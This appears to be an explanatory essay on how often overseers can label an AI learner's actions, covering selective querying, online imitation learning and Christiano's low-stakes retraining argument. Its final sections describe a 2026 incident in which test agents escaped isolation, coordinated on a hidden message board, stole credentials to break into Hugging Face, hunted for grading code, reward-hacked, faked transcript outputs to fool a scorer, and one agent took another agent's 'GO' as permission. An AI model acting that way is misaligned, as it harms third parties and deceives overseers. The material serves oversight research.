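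A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* asked how much of AlphaZero's stability depends on this fixed check, and suggested altering the program so that the model could affect which side was scored as the winner. Yudkowsky made a similar point with an imaginary Go program that plays better the longer it runs. One could train a second network to reach the same conclusions faster, let that one run for longer, and repeat. Without a final score, the program would have no measure of whether it was still improving.

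Some recent systems that distil in rounds or stages omit such a check or use a model to do it. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model screens solutions for factual, arithmetical and logical errors before they enter the training data. It is instructed to lean towards accepting a statement when it is unsure. If, for example, 20% of the solutions are wrong, and the check catches four in five of these and passes every correct one, about 5% of the solutions that enter the training data are wrong. If the same model writes and checks the solutions, the remaining mistakes are ones it accepts as correct, and training on them could make them more common.

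*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes its training as "Distillation and Amplification", but its teacher is a separate and more capable DeepSeek model. The student learns from 5 million examples of the teacher using tools. It then practises recovering from mistakes by producing a corrected answer from a failed attempt and a critique of that attempt. Because the teacher does not learn from the student, the student's errors cannot build up in the teacher from round to round, but the teacher's abilities limit what the student can learn.

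*CycleDistill* (2025) shows how one bad round can affect later ones. It trains translation models in cycles on their own translations. When wrong or mismatched translations entered the data in one cycle, scores fell by as much as 30 to 40 points on chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Later cycles built on the flawed data, which made recovery harder. Training on accurate translations repaired much of the damage, but only after someone had noticed the errors. Even without such errors, a second cycle did not always help. In one variant, an 8-billion-parameter model's score for Nepali rose from 12.5 to 54.4 in the first cycle and was 54.3 after the second.

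Exact checks prevent this kind of accident, but they do not guarantee that improvements build on each other. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model wrote small programs to transform text strings, an interpreter ran them, and the model trained on its own verified outputs. It improved in every round, but the gains did not accelerate. When both models had enough attempts at each problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one in every series of rounds. Training had mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Iterated amplification aims to get past this limit by combining answers, since ten copies that each work on part of a question may find an answer that no single copy would reach in any number of attempts.

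## Can the overseer be asked often enough, and is that enough for safety?

A model overseer can label states about as fast as the learner reaches them, but human overseers cannot keep up with long agent runs. Researchers have found ways to ask the overseer less often, most of which rely on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty. Even if the labels are frequent and correct, the learner is safe only if it cannot do much harm before the next update.

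### What a label costs

Labels from a teacher model take the least compute, since one pass over a 10,000-token response yields 10,000 of them. A reward model also needs only one pass, but it usually returns a single score. If an agent's run becomes ten times as long, the reward model must process ten times as much text and still returns one score.

Human overseers are far slower. At one minute per action, a person labelling an agent's actions as DAgger requires would need nearly 17 hours for a run of 1,000 actions. Judging only the result can be quicker, unless the judge has to know how the agent achieved it.

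A recent investigation gives an idea of how long it takes to judge long runs when models help people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours per transcript, or roughly a century of full-time work for the whole set. At the highest speed that OpenAI allowed the investigators, models could read the whole set in about ten minutes.

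The investigators therefore had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which also covered analysing more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR was reconstructing an incident, not labelling training data, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of a label.

The models' analysis was often unreliable. One model overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR worries that their summaries were too charitable. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the models had produced well over a thousand pages. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

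| Overseer | Work involved | Labels from one run | Main limit on long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher model | One pass over the text | One per token | Labels may get worse late in the run |
| Reward model | One pass over the text | Usually one | It learned from judgements of older text |
| Human | Reading the run, or enough of it to judge | One, or one per action | Hours or days of work |
| Human helped by models | Many passes by models, then human checks | One detailed judgement | People can check only a small part of the models' work |

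Models can also read everything and refer only a few cases to people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a system of this kind that the company introduced after the break-in. Models monitor the agents' written reasoning and alert staff when an action looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This takes little staff time, but staff see only what the monitor flags.

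### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A learner can also decide when to ask. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies one that queries an expert only when the answers so far leave the best action in doubt.

The expert is noisy, meaning that in each state it picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. The learner tries to match an ideal policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. The *margin* is the probability of that action minus the probability of the runner-up. For example, an expert who brakes 70% of the time and accelerates the other 30% has a margin of 0.4.

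The learner considers every model of the expert that fits the answers reasonably well. In a new state, it estimates the margin and works out how far the other models' estimates could be from its own. In the simplest case, with two actions, it asks if

estimated margin ≤ largest possible difference.

Suppose the learner estimates a margin of 0.4 in favour of braking. If the other models can differ from this estimate by at most 0.1, they all score braking higher too, so another label would not change the learner's action. If they can differ by 0.5, some may score accelerating higher, so the learner asks the overseer for a label.

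Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let n be the number of times, over all runs, that the ideal policy would reach a state with a margin of ε or less. If learning is equally hard at every step, the number of questions is at most about

T·n + T²·R·D/ε²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. R is the loss that the learner's prediction method incurs while it learns the expert's probabilities, and is about ln M for M candidate models. D, the *eluder dimension*, is roughly the number of states in a row that can each surprise the learner, although earlier answers seemed to settle the matter. For linear models it grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

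If the margin on the ideal policy's path is always above ε, n is zero and the number of questions hardly grows with the number of runs. Close calls can require many more questions, since halving ε quadruples the second term. The learner's total shortfall has a similar limit, without the factor D.

DAgger would need an expert with a clear preference in every state the learner might reach. Sekhari and colleagues need one only in the states that the ideal policy reaches. They consider this more realistic, because a human driver may know what to do on a familiar road but not in a rare emergency. The weaker condition can be enough because the learner and the ideal policy are still in the same state when they first disagree. A learner that seldom goes wrong in the states the ideal policy reaches will seldom end up where the expert is unsure. Each departure can spoil up to T steps, which explains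 one factor of T in both terms.

As in the setting that Sriraman and colleagues studied, a learner that cannot ask questions may need exponentially many noisy demonstrations, here on the order of 2^T. But selective querying can only reduce the number of questions so far. In one construction with 10,000 separate decisions and 100 candidate models, any learner that asks fewer than 100 questions makes at least about 100 extra mistakes on some version of the problem. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the selective learner performed as well as learners that asked about every state, while asking far fewer questions.

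The method also works with several experts who have different strengths, such as motorway and city driving. The learner can follow the majority of those who are confident in the current state. Every question then goes to all the experts, so each question takes more labelling work.

These guarantees assume that one of the candidate models describes the expert exactly, and that the expert's most likely action is the right one to copy. A large neural network also has too many possible settings to check every one that fits the data. In practice, a developer would need a rougher measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among a few separately trained models.

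### Asking when plausible models disagree

Sekhari and colleagues' learner starts afresh in each run. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a learner that has only one run, with no resets, so it can't start over after a serious mistake.

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each weighted by its plausibility, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers a model only if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more plausible ones. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to act instead.

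| | Brake | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 20% | – |
| Second model | 60% | 40% | – |
| Learner | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If one model always braked and the other always accelerated, the learner would always ask. If the two agreed completely, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves once the recommendations clearly stop matching the mix they want. The learner had about half a million candidate models. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it queried the overseer an average of 487 times per simulation, and no client left. Only about three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the learner queried the overseer on about 4% of those steps.

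The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Let w be the weight that the true model has at the start and A the number of possible actions. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the learner takes the true model seriously throughout. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step t, then on average

Σ θₜ³ ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum has a finite limit even over an endless run, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But if all the models in the restaurant example start out equally plausible, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to help predict how many questions the learner will ask. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a tighter limit is possible.

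They also prove that if a disaster would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the learner in charge, as long as the true model stays among those the learner treats as plausible. A limit on total loss gives no such protection, since one terrible decision among millions barely changes the average. However, the upper bound on the learner's risk falls very slowly as the demonstrator's risk falls, so the demonstrator's risk must be astronomically small for the guarantee to be useful.

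The result requires the list to include the true model, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. The developer also has to set α well below w without knowing w. The demonstrator must be available at any moment, although requests for help become less frequent over time.

### Confident mistakes

Both methods detect when the student is uncertain, so they miss errors it makes confidently. Suppose a student has learned that 8 × 3 is 18 and gives that answer a probability of 99%. Neither method would lead it to ask the overseer, although it needs correction more than a student that splits its probability between 18 and 24.

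If the true model is on the learner's list, a confident mistake is unlikely, because the true model would disagree with the others until the overseer's answers ruled them out. But if it is missing, all the remaining models can agree on the wrong action. Training several networks may not help, since they may all have the same gap in their data. If Pomerleau had trained ten networks on the road with the ditch on the right, all ten might have learned to steer by the ditch.

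Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because rewarding a learner for repeating one of its overseer's systematic errors also makes the learner less likely to be uncertain about that error.

### The low-stakes argument

In 2021, Christiano proposed dealing with unfamiliar states without having to recognise them in advance. A developer lets the model act, labels the decisions that actually come up, and keeps retraining. This can work if the situation is *low-stakes*, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much. Christiano's aim is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most order

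ρk√T.

An aligned model here is one that makes the decisions its developer would want.

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost if every later decision is aligned. It closely resembles the recoverability u.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. The developer can train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions over the whole period of use, not just in one run.

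The argument starts with an aligned model that makes all T decisions, then replaces its decisions with the actual model's, one at a time. Let Uₜ(y) be the total value to expect if the model chooses y at step t and every later decision is aligned. If the aligned choice is y*ₜ and the actual one is yₜ, the replacement at step t costs

Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ).

These differences sum to the total loss, much as in the proof of DAgger's uTε bound. Each compares two choices in a state that the actual model reached. If the developer trains the model to maximize Uₜ, the total is the kind of regret that online learning can bound. For convex losses, standard methods keep it to order √T, however the states change over time. Christiano works through a delay of one decision and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

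Suppose a wrong decision costs at most €10. The table treats the unknown constant in the formula as 1.

| Delay k | Decisions T | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | €10,000 | €0.01 |
| 100 | 1 million | €1 million | €1 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | €10 million | €10 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | €100 million | €1 |

In the third row, the limit equals the loss from getting every decision wrong, so it provides no protection. The fourth row is better because the model has more time to benefit from retraining.

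The delay is measured in decisions, not hours, so running more agents at once makes it longer. If 1,000 agents each make one decision a minute and the model is retrained once a day, k is 1.44 million decisions.

### Are the labels right, and does training work?

The argument assumes that the developer can measure Uₜ correctly, at least on average. Christiano does not expect this to be possible in practice, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. The low-stakes case is meant to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing catastrophes, and the argument does not solve either.

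Wrong labels cause a loss that retraining does not reduce. If 1% of the labels in the table's first row are consistently wrong, and each leads to a €10 mistake, the loss is €100,000, ten times the limit shown. This loss also grows in proportion to T rather than √T. Christiano points out that even if every change is slow and small, the world could deteriorate over thousands of steps that people do not understand.

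OpenAI's account of the break-in describes fresh labels that were wrong. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behaviour. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. These labels were for states the learner had just reached, so labelling more often in the same way would not have helped.

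The √T limit also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Christiano answers that the comparison should be with the best model that training can find. If training falls short of the ideal, it limits both aligned and unaligned models. Any workable plan for alignment must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of what the argument requires.

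Christiano considered the experiments known in 2021 broadly consistent with this. Less encouragingly, Wolf and colleagues had over-optimised models that they could not repair by further training. Restarting from an older version avoids that problem but does not undo what the newer model has already done.

### Mistakes that come due after release

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned how much a regret limit can guarantee once developers release a model. Suppose the limit allows 10,000 mistakes in total, and the model made 9,000 in training. It could then get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding the limit.

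Christiano agreed. A developer could prevent this by using up all the allowed mistakes during training, but would have to know the exact limit and find every possible mistake, which Christiano called extremely infeasible. The guarantee covers average performance over a long series of questions, with corrections along the way. After release, a model could perform arbitrarily badly until it received new training data, and after a catastrophe there may be no chance to retrain it.

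Christiano plans to use the guarantee on tasks where good average performance is enough, such as testing whether another model is safe. If the model that runs the tests fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, but the tested model does not necessarily behave disastrously 10% of the time. Developers can repeat the tests before they release anything. This depends on somebody being able to tell when a test has failed, as do the checks in iterated amplification.

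Dai then asked about models that need human feedback. If mistakes that were missing from training appear after release, people may be far too slow to correct systems that think much faster than they do. A developer would have to either wait for feedback, and perhaps lose to competitors, or carry on without enough of it.

Christiano accepted that any machine learning system has this problem, and proposed breaking questions down until people have to answer only very simple ones, or none at all. Christiano thought this was more likely than not to work, assuming that iterated amplification itself works. If it failed, developers could broaden the training data to include situations that seem likely to arise, but they would have no formal guarantee.

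The low-stakes argument also depends on developers still being able to retrain their models. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a future in which AI systems do almost all the important mental work. People might have no equally efficient alternative, and the systems might already control what people would need to hand the work to someone else. If so, developers could no longer use new labels to update the systems.

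### A break-in that took a week to detect

The attack on Hugging Face happened much faster than the response to it. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended to keep each agent isolated. METR found that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

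The dates below come from METR's investigation, OpenAI's account and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
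| 11 July, afternoon | An agent runs its own commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

The agents got from reading files to running commands in about half a day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity eight days after the compromise began, and any retraining could only have come after that. By Christiano's definition, sharing the stolen credentials with other agents may have done little harm in itself, because no more harm would have followed if every later decision had been aligned. Most of the harm came from the decisions of hundreds of other agents before anyone stepped in. The delay k can therefore matter even when ρ is small.

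Some agents did hesitate. One recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Asking when in doubt makes an agent safer only if it asks the right overseer and can wait for an answer. The six-minute deadline was also much shorter than the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its staff to assess a severe alert.

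The incident is limited evidence about retraining, because the agents were taking a test and nobody was labelling their decisions to correct them. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced its safeguards, and its monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, much of the delay was avoidable. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

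The case does not show that learner-induced shift caused the behaviour either, because METR did not investigate how it arose in training. However, the agents were often stuck on tasks without a known solution. A group of 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which would give them a label for situations where the right answer is to give up.

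The agents also interfered with the records that an overseer would need. METR found faked commands or outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts. The fakes were small tests and easy to spot. The agents meant them to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Christiano's argument explicitly requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process, and such access could make that harder to guarantee.
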